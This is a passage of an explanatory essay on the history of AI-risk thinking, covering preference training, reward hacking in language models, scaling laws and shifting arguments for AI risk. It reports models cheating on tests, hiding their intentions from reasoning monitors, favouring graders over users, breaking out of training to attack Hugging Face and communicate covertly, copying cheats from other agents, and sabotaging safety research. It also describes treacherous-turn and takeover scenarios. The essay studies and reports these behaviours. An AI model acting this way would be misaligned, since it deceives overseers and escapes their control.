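In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied preference learning to GPT-2, an early language model. They asked people to compare pieces of its text and trained the model on those choices. For summaries, they collected 60,000 comparisons, and the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the original article, which was an easy way to be accurate and appealed to hurried judges.

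The same project had an accident that resembled Samuel's give-away checkers. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The judges had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to write nothing else.

OpenAI then improved the method for summarizing text in 2020 and extended it to following instructions in general with InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year, and other developers also adopted preference training.

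The method was the same, but it now had much less to teach. The backflipping robot began with random movements, so the comparisons had to convey the whole task. A pretrained language model can already write a sensible answer, and the comparisons mainly teach it which of its possible answers to give. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model in training gives its answer, and p_old is the probability the original model would have given it. A larger β increases the penalty for answers the original model would hardly ever have written. The penalty reduces the net reward for strange high-scoring answers. The boat agent's training included nothing comparable.

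The problem of agents seeking approval persisted in chatbots. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that chatbots tended to agree with users' opinions, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered them to a correct one. Rewards can also have odd side effects. OpenAI explained in April 2026 that several of its models had become fixated on goblins because a reward for a "Nerdy" personality had favored answers that mentioned mischievous creatures.

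### Rewards for right answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train such models partly on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar method in January 2025.

Training language models with automated checks made them more like the game-playing agents of the 2010s. A person ranking answers may notice cheating, but a program that checks code detects only what its tests cover. Reward hacking became a practical problem for the most capable systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) reviews the evidence. It was written for MIRI, which argues that AI is extremely dangerous and has some interest in alarming examples, but many of the review's examples come from AI developers themselves. In tests that METR published in June 2025,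 a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the figure to 95 percent.

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that they could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. But when they changed the reward to penalize bad intentions found this way, the model learned to conceal them and went on cheating. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their methods of cheating have become more elaborate.

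Two results from July 2026 bear more directly on the old argument about seizing the reward. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, gave a version of o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model strongly favored what the program would reward, increasingly so as training went on. This counts against the most reassuring reading of Turner's point, since training seems to have made the model give more weight to the grading program.

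In the same month, OpenAI models in training broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. They had already exploited an internal OpenAI system for over two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the flaws the models had used and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate.

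Better tests would help, but only to a limited extent. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove from five assumptions that an optimized agent will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover, whichever alignment method developers use. They adapt an economic model of employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. But neglecting an unmeasured duty is a much milder fault than attacking the grader, and the theorem does not show how often such neglect will lead to serious harm.

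### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether one agent's cheating affects others. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to treat the test as a special case, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

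In team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic label said "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave these results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
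| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The team figure of 33 percent was largely due to one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

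On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32 percent if the first record had also been empty. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the habit seems to have depended on the conversation rather than on a lasting change in the agent.

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating ended at only 12 percent. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread must depend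 a good deal on the task.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In a team chat with an honest warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when it was labeled "accepted". Agents may have copied the cheat because they took the label as permission, or simply because the record showed them a method that works. Changing only the label changed how many agents cheated, which supports the first explanation, but many agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

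Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This does not show that Anthropic's models are immune, since another 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also covered only programming problems that had no honest way to pass, and an agent that can earn a good score honestly has less reason to copy a cheat.

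None of the models was in training during the experiments, and they received no reward for cheating. The results therefore concern what models do with habits and concepts they already have. They don't show how those habits arose, or whether training later models on a shared record full of accepted cheats would make them worse.

### What depended on starting from nothing

The boat agent was trained from scratch on the game alone, so it had no way to learn that the aim of a race is to finish. Language models can explain what a race is and can usually infer what their users want, but this has not ended reward hacking. Some models write in their reasoning that they are about to cheat, and then do it.

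The worry about flawed measures carried over almost unchanged, and it applies even without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a network that learned to diagnose pneumonia from labeled X-rays. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of fault more serious because the system acts and can search for more ways to raise its score.

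The danger from random exploration has diminished. An agent that starts with no knowledge may have to put a mop in an electrical socket to learn that this is dangerous, but a language model has already learned about electricity from its training text. The worry about learned goals is still relevant but harder to analyze. Researchers could assume that any goals AlphaZero had came from the games it played, while a language model's goals could also have come from anything in its pretraining text.

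The argument that an agent will permanently seize control of its reward has carried over least securely to language models. It assumes that the agent values reward itself and plans far ahead. The o3 experiment is some evidence for the first assumption, but in the known cases of cheating, including the attack on Hugging Face, the models seem to have been trying to pass particular tests. These cases are serious even without a plan to control the reward permanently, and longer tasks could make such a plan more attractive.

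Pretraining has also created problems and remedies that the older theory did not predict. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat during training also became more deceptive and sabotaged safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed prevented much of this. The remedy is incomplete, and nobody fully understands why it works. A likely reason is that cheating with permission and cheating against the rules mean different things in human writing, so a model learns different lessons about itself from the same act. The boat agent had not learned from human writing, so telling it that it was allowed to go in circles would have made no difference.

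## How language models overtook the expected approaches

For most of AI's history, researchers expected language to come late because they thought a machine would have to understand the world before it could talk about it sensibly. But fluent writing arrived before most other general abilities, from neural networks that learned to predict text. Hardly any of the risk arguments made before 2018 were about such a machine.

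### Language as a late step

In 1962 Good linked programming a computer in ordinary language with near-perfect translation and deep semantic analysis, or working out what sentences mean. In his paper on ultraintelligent machines, he wanted teacher and machine to be able to instruct each other quickly, and he suspected that scientific imagination depends on something closer to natural language than to formal logic. He warned designers not to ignore meaning, but added that they might not need a detailed theory of it, because a neural network with well-chosen parameters would "largely take care of it" by learning from experience.

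Few researchers shared this hope in the following decade. According to Kay (1973), American officials and military officers who were unhappy with the results of their funding helped bring about an inquiry into machine translation, and its report ended the field's "euphoric days". Wilks (1978) describes the linguist Noam Chomsky's theories as partly a reaction to the failure of machine translation, since they made a solid theory of syntax a precondition for any progress with machines and language.

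AI researchers thought the missing ingredient was knowledge. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that could discuss a small imaginary world in English. In one version, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence"; in the other, because "they advocated revolution". Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. Someone translating into French has to know this too, because French has different words for masculine and feminine "they". The answer depends on what councilmen and demonstrators tend to want, not on grammar. Michie concluded that "machine translation can only be solved by knowledge-based systems", and that resolving the ambiguities in a text might take anything its writer knew. An MIT paper from the same decade, *Artificial Intelligence, Language,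 and the Study of Knowledge*, similarly called for a theory of intelligence that was "knowledge-oriented rather than power-oriented".

Michie was right that good translation takes a great deal of knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to work out how to represent that knowledge before machines could acquire it. Language models learned things like what councilmen are afraid of without anyone encoding them by hand.

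### Predicting the next word

Claude Shannon came to language as an engineer who wanted to know how efficiently a cable could carry messages. That depends on how predictable the messages are, so he needed no theory of meaning. In 1948 he produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before. The result had grammatical stretches but made no sense. Three years later he had people guess the next letter of a passage, and they evidently knew a lot that helped them predict text. He estimated that a letter carries only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information for a reader who has seen the previous hundred, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

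A program that only counts words can't get nearly as far. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and most of the sensible ones never appear in any collection of text. Good considered estimating the probability of something that has never happened one of the main difficulties in building an intelligent machine. He had published a partial solution in 1953, based on an idea of Turing's. If N observations include n₁ things seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be something new is about n₁/N. Engineers later used this formula in speech recognition programs. But it gives only the total probability of all the unseen sequences, and does not show which are plausible.

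Neural networks can fill this gap because they represent similar words by similar numbers, so what a network learns about cats also affects its predictions about dogs. Early versions read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose track of the beginning. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 as a design for translation, avoids this by letting each position in the text draw directly on the others. The network computes one list of numbers, q, from the current word and another, kᵢ, from each word i that it can draw on. It then takes information from word i in proportion to

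e^(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. In Winograd's example, the position for "they" can draw on "councilmen" and "feared" at the same time. The network also handles all the positions at once during training, so engineers could train much larger networks in a reasonable time.

In the essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, a skeptic about scaling recalls that as late as 2017, neural networks could not "do" language the way they could "do" images.

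### What each GPT model added

In 2017, OpenAI got an early hint of what language models could learn when it trained a network to predict the next character in millions of Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. OpenAI then switched to transformers and built the GPT series.

| Model | Parameters | What it showed that earlier models had not |
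|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 117 million | After pretraining on books, one network could learn many language tasks with a little further training on each |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1.5 billion | A model could attempt tasks such as summarizing without further training, and could write several coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | A model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input |

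GPT-1 still needed labeled examples and a separately adjusted copy for each task. GPT-2 needed neither, but it often did the tasks poorly, such as summarizing an article when the user added "TL;DR" at the end. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern considered GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt a difference in kind, because nobody had designed the network to do this. OpenAI had barely changed the architecture, so the improvement came from size and data.

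Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence that GPT-3 did more than recite its training text. With a few examples in its input, it answered two-digit additions almost perfectly and about 80 percent of three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right and fewer than 10 percent of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was computing sums rather than recalling them.

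*larger language models may disappoint you* argues more modestly that most of the advance came with the smallest of the new models, and that greater size mainly "de-noises" existing abilities. That fits two-digit addition, which the smaller model could do unreliably. It fits three-digit addition less well, because the smaller model succeeded in fewer than one case in ten, and an ability that shows up so rarely would be easy to miss.

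In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that the consensus at first was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, and that within half a year researchers were saying they had seen GPT-3 coming.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had some reason to expect a larger model to work. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published four months before GPT-3, found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computation. For the number of parameters N, if data and computation are plentiful, the law is

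L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, the average of −log p that pretraining lowers, and N_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their experiments. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which is a cut of 16 percent. If the loss was 3, it falls to about 2.5, and the typical probability the model gives to the right next word rises from 5 to 8 percent. The gains are steady but expensive. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

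This formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that a large enough model would predict every word with certainty. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains, later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove. A common version also includes D, the number of words or word pieces in the training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

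A network needs enough parameters (N) to store what can be learned from its training text, and enough pieces of text (D) to train those parameters well. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, an approximation that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) draws from work published in 2022. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A computer performing a million billion operations a second would take ten years to do that many.

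Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend additional computation mainly on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind found that developers should increase the amount of training text just as fast as model size. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with about the same amount of training computation.

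The laws made scaling a safer investment, since developers could train small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. However, they could not tell from the curve that three-digit addition would appear somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The curve was also not guaranteed to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between settings, not as a universal theorem. Even Gwern suspected in early 2020, based on other companies' results, that the curves were starting to bend and that models much larger than 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify.

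### Why prediction can teach facts and reasoning

Learning to predict the next word can teach a model about more than words, because what makes a word likely is often a fact about the world. Only a model that has learned the capital of Mongolia can give a high probability to "Ulaanbaatar" at the right point in an encyclopedia. The same is true of predicting the next line of a proof, the next move in a chess record, or the answer to a sum in a textbook.

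A network can also do well by memorizing, and Gwern tried to explain why it would learn a general method instead. Tens of thousands of memorized sums may take up no more space in a network than a general method of adding, so memorizing is easier at first. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and far more for longer numbers. If the training text is varied enough, a network that memorizes either runs out of space or keeps making mistakes, so training increasingly favors the general method.

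The effect of learning something on the average loss also depends on how often it helps. Suppose it raises the probability of the right word from 10 to 90 percent, which lowers the loss on that word by log 9, or about 2.2. If it helps with one word in 10,000, the average loss falls by 0.00022. A reasoning skill that helps with one word in a million lowers the average by only 0.0000022. This agrees with Gwern's observation in 2022 that models memorize a huge number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning. It also explains how a large model can gain an important new ability when its loss improves only slightly.

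This argument shows that reasoning would reduce the loss, but not that training will produce a model that can reason. GPT-2 was trained on the same kind of text with the same objective and was very bad at arithmetic. The case that training produces reasoning therefore rests more on the results of larger models than on theory, and before 2020 a reasonable person could have doubted it.

Prediction also teaches a model to imitate mistakes. A model that predicts homework well must give some probability to the wrong answer a careless student would write. Pretraining gives a model abilities but doesn't determine when it will use them, so developers later added training on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

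### Who bet on scale

In 2016 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, ranked the methods of learning by comparing intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, in which a machine predicts some parts of its data from others, was the cake itself. Learning from labeled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He reasoned that a machine learning from rewards gets just one number every so often, whereas a machine that predicts its data can learn from every piece of it.

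Developers later built language models in roughly this way, although rewards have since become a much larger part of training than LeCun's cherry suggested. But LeCun did not think text would be enough. In January 2022 he gave the example that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a far larger GPT would not learn it. Language models were soon answering questions about such situations correctly.

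In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay that became the usual statement of the case for scale. Neuron Makers' *The Bitter Lesson* quotes its claim that seventy years of research favored "general methods that leverage computation". The essay was right about the broad direction, but it did not single out text, so someone who fully agreed with it could have kept training agents to play games.

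DeepMind put most of its effort into reward-trained agents and ideas from neuroscience, while OpenAI, which had begun in much the same way, bet increasingly on large text predictors. The two laboratories had similar resources but disagreed about what was worth training. By Gwern's figures, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had announced in 2017. Google, DeepMind's owner, had also invented the transformer.

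That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to notes that Gwern later added to the 2022 essay, Google merged its two AI laboratories and told DeepMind to focus on a competing language model, Gemini. This ended work on a successor to Gato, a single network DeepMind had trained on hundreds of tasks, including playing games and controlling a robot arm.

Gwern's forecasting record is among the best of anyone's. The 2020 essay defended the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks and learning methods become generally intelligent if they get enough varied experience at a large enough scale. Gwern correctly expected trillion-parameter models to be affordable and useful. The mistakes were mostly about how people would respond. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, but by 2022 several had built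 their own versions. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared six months later and its rivals hurried to follow. Gwern has since called that prediction the most important wrong one in the essay.

### Two readings of Yudkowsky's record

Critics often say that Yudkowsky dismissed the approach that succeeded, and his early writing contains plenty of evidence for this. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that symbolic AI and the belief that intelligence has to emerge in a neural network were both "flat wrong". He wrote that thought had to be programmed by hand, with a lot of hard work. Ten years later he remarked that neural networks had failed for 30 years to produce real AI, and told a commenter, "I'm no fan of neurons". He also wrote that the usual artificial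 neural network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his 2008 post criticized a bad argument, which was that logic had failed to produce intelligence, so neural networks must be the answer. He pointed out that this follows only if there are no other possibilities, and that knowing ten thousand ways to fail does not show what will work. He granted that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network, worked well on a wide class of problems. He also praised a running robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, each of which its builders understood. On this reading, which Gwern has defended, Yudkowsky objected mainly to networks that nobody could understand, and his real mistake was about timing. Almost everybody made that mistake, since the best neural networks of 2008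 could do little more than win contests at reading handwritten digits.

Yudkowsky's argument against the enthusiasts was sound, but his mistake went beyond timing. He expected neural networks to take longer, and he also thought that people would have to understand intelligence in order to build it. His own plans left neural networks out. The robot is a weak counterexample, because he admired it for being fully understood, whereas nobody fully understood GPT-3.

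Yudkowsky's later comments also concern how far a method could go, not only timing. In *AlphaGo* (2016), a forum discussion of DeepMind's Go program, a participant reported that Yudkowsky considered the result a big deal. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to general AI. He said the approach had already gone further with GPT-4 than he had expected, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He still did not claim to know whether it would reach general AI. In a talk the same year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer.

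Another accusation against Yudkowsky rests on a faulty recollection. A contributor to an online forum wrote several times that Yudkowsky had favored symbolic AI over deep learning in a Facebook discussion sometime between 2015 and 2017, and others repeated the claim. In January 2026 the contributor looked up the old comments, found that the recollection was wrong in important details, and marked it as unreliable. The claim was also hard to reconcile with the 2008 post, in which Yudkowsky wrote that conventional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

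### Four different errors

People who say that someone "got AI wrong" may mean that the person misjudged which method would succeed, when it would succeed, how general it would be, or how well humans would be able to understand it. These errors do not always occur together, and they affect arguments about risk in different ways.

Michie was wrong about the method translation would require. By 2008 there was already some evidence against him, because Google had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of text although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. A person Yudkowsky met at a conference took this as a victory for learning over logic. Yudkowsky answered that the team's ignorance of Arabic was no more significant than the poor chess of Deep Blue's programmers. The comparison was fair, but it left out the more important point that a large enough body of text had replaced the linguists.

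Good was largely right about the method, but he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, which was much too early. Legg came much closer on the date but expected more help from neuroscience than language models needed. A risk argument can hold even if the date it assumes is wrong. For example, in 2008 Yudkowsky noted that researchers took 17 years to get from the perceptron to backpropagation, an idea that looks obvious in hindsight. He used this against people who thought safety could wait because AI was 30 years away, since the theory needed to make AI safe might take just as long.

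Some predictions were wrong about generality, meaning which abilities would arrive together. If understanding Winograd's sentence about the councilmen takes knowledge of almost all of social life, a machine that understands it should be close to human in most other ways. So in the early 2010s researchers turned sentences of this kind into a test of machine intelligence. By 2019 a language model could get about 90 percent of them right, but it could not do any person's job. Anyone who had planned to start worrying when machines passed the test would have worried early or learned to ignore the warning. Still, the result did not show that language was a narrow skill, because the same kind of model later learned to program and do mathematics.

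Yudkowsky's record is better on legibility. He did not expect neural networks to win, but he described fairly well what would worry people if they did. In a 2008 book chapter, he warned that neural networks were opaque and that nobody could easily change this, because the people who improved them had not been thinking about long-term safety. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with many powerful, publicly available techniques that could produce a dangerous AI, but that nobody could use to build a safe one without starting over.

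Nobody seems to have expected that an opaque machine would also explain itself in fluent English. This fluency makes language models look easier to understand than they are. The computer scientist David Bau told Yascha Mounk in an interview that models switch between English, Chinese and other languages in their written reasoning unless developers train them to keep it readable. Even then, a model may use English words with meanings of its own, or reach its answer by a process that its written reasoning doesn't reflect. When a person asks a language model why it did something, it produces more predicted text, unlike MYCIN, which responded to a doctor typing WHY by displaying the rule it was actually applying.

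## How the case for AI risk changed, and who made it

In the 2000s, people who thought AI might end humanity mostly argued about it on a few mailing lists and blogs. By the end of 2023, the heads of several AI companies and the president of the European Commission had publicly repeated the warning. By then the main reasons for the warning had changed, and some people asked whether to trust a conclusion that stays the same when the reasons for it change.

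### A small community with influential readers

*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky's latest book, dates most of the basic texts to between 2005 and 2008. Many appeared on two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The community overlapped with academic philosophy, through Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

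The audience was small, but it included people who went on to build AI. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025), Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called him critical in the decision to start the company. Anyone who warns that AI could destroy the world also tells people how powerful it could be, and Transformer's *Book Review* describes the warnings as intoxicating as well as alarming.

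Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public in 2014, and funding followed. Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI in 2012, later helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By 2020, according to the advice group 80,000 Hours, arguments about AI had motivated millions of dollars of donations and many career changes.

### From one argument to several

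In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined what these people believed. He found three features in Bostrom's case: the danger came from AI with the wrong goals, its abilities would jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe was therefore likely.

As in Yudkowsky's version, a sudden jump in ability was the reason one system could take over and people would get no second try. The jump also made a "treacherous turn" plausible, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If abilities grow gradually instead, some weaker AI should try to deceive people first and do it badly.

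By 2019 other arguments had become prominent, and most of them did without the jump.

| Argument | How things go wrong | Sudden jump needed? | AI with wrong goals needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic case | One AI leaps ahead and takes over | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs run more and more of the economy, and human values stop mattering | No | Yes |
| Misuse | People use AI to do great harm | No | No |
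| Conflict | AI makes war between great powers more likely | No | No |
| Competition | Rivalry forces people to give up things they value | No | No |
| Lock-in | A totalitarian government uses AI to make itself permanent | No | No |

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were the main supporters of the argument that people could gradually lose control to AIs. In the classic case, a single AI takes over, which it can do only if it is far ahead of every other AI. Gradual loss of control can happen without such a lead if AIs in general are far ahead of people.

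One objection is that people would correct the fault while the machines were still weak. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary replied that a fault can be easy to see but hard to fix, and that a flawed system may still be useful enough to keep. Developers have since treated reward hacking in much the same way, continuing to use systems that do it. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with people arguing after each one about what to do, and was confident only that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough for people to fix the problem.

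Adamczewski also found that the newer arguments were less detailed, and that the harms from misuse, war and competition would rarely be existential. It was often unclear why these dangers were specific to AI rather than common to any powerful technology.

### Garfinkel's complaint

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, thought the classic case had received too little scrutiny for something that guided so much money and so many careers. In a long interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that little writing existed beyond Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and that very few skeptical experts had gone through the argument point by point. Hanson had done so for takeoff, but nobody of his stature had done it for the rest of the argument.

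Garfinkel objected to reasoning from the number of possible designs. Theorists had argued that a future machine would probably do harm, because most possible goals would lead a capable machine to do so. Garfinkel argued that the risk depends on whether the process that produces the machine favors safe designs. For example, most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, only one of about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed windows has them all closed, but engineers choose that one every time.

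This is a good reply to anyone who merely counts goals, but it doesn't show that training favors safe ones. An engineer can see that a window is open, but perfect behavior in training doesn't reveal whether a network has learned the right goal, as the agent that ran past its coin showed.

He also expected gradual progress to bring small failures before large ones. Competent systems would misbehave, and perhaps deceive their designers, before any system was important enough for this to be disastrous. He compared the situation to climate change, which people have handled badly, but much better than they would have if the climate had changed overnight.

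Garfinkel still thought AI safety work was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But he doubted the arguments people had developed in detail, and the ones he found more plausible amounted to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". He did not want to recommend spending millions based on those.

Other researchers had similar doubts. The Alignment Newsletter summarized conversations with four who were optimistic about safety, including the newsletter's own writer. All four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in AI progress were fairly unlikely.

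Adamczewski wrote three and a half years before ChatGPT's release, and Garfinkel gave his interview more than two years before it, so language models did not start the move away from the classic case.

### What language models added

ChatGPT let anyone try a fairly capable AI. Researchers could also replace some thought experiments with actual experiments, such as testing whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The results did not all favor the pessimists. Garfinkel had asked why machines that could learn to recognize faces and fly helicopters could not also learn what people want. Language models later learned a good deal about this.

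He was also right to forecast that small failures would come first. Models have deceived people, sabotaged code and broken into outside computers without doing irreparable damage. But these failures are useful as warnings only if people act on them, and OpenAI kept training its models after the attack on Hugging Face.

The models also changed the minds of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023, Hinton announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was also struck that thousands of identical copies of a digital network can learn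 different things and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do. Bengio wrote that year that he too now expected human-level AI much sooner than he had before.

Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks, and the performance of models seems to have influenced them more than Bostrom's theory did, so their support is partly independent of the classic case. But they had mostly changed their minds about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how capable it would be, and arriving earlier would not make it more hostile. LeCun saw the same models and still thought the danger was greatly exaggerated.

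In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it.

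The May statement gave no reasons. Someone who feared a superintelligence with the wrong goals could sign it alongside someone who feared that terrorists would use a chatbot to design a virus. This helped attract signatures, but the list of signers did not show which argument each of them believed or what they wanted governments to do.

Politicians responded quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The Commission later chose Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

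### A conclusion that outlives its reasons

After attending a conference in January 2019, Richard Ngo, a newcomer to AI safety, raised the suspicion that people in the field might believe in the risk because they wanted to. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six distinct arguments for taking the problem seriously. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, this is a warning sign of such motivated belief, especially if people's friends value the belief.

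He considered it only weak evidence and suggested three innocent explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments, then come to disagree with them and found other arguments. Some early supporters might have changed their minds. Or outsiders might have misunderstood the early supporters, who later stressed different parts of what they had always believed. He guessed that no single explanation accounted for everything.

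A commenter objected that important fields also change the reasons they give for their conclusions. How much such a change should count against a conclusion depends on how much more often it happens when the conclusion is false than when it is true. Suppose 90 percent of fields with a false conclusion change their reasons, and 70 percent of fields with a true one do. Someone who began at even odds should then lower their confidence to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44 percent. A drop that small is a reason to check the new arguments carefully rather than dismiss them.

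Ngo also offered a comparison with nuclear weapons, which he credited to Beth Barnes. People who worried about them in the 1930s, before anybody had built one, could have had several quite different reasons, and they would have been right to worry even though some of those reasons would look silly today.

Some of the later arguments about AI refine earlier ones. Theorists first worried that programmers would write down the wrong goal. When it became clear that the goal would come from training, they worried that training would produce the wrong one, which is the same problem at a different stage. Ngo later decided that several of his six arguments were aspects of a single one, which he called the "second species" argument, so the number of distinct arguments depends partly on how people group them.

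Other arguments are older than they look. An early participant told Ngo that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to extrapolate human wishes had already taken human fallibility seriously, and that some people had wanted a single AI in charge partly because they feared competition between many AIs. Most of the "new" arguments of 2019 were on a list of dangers that the Serbelloni group drew up in 1972, before anyone had written the classic case in its later form.

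A few arguments, such as the core of Good's case for an intelligence explosion, never relied on a particular AI design, so the success of neural networks gave people little reason to drop them.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate honest revision from excuses:

- Dates. An argument that appeared in print before critics damaged the old one was probably not an excuse.
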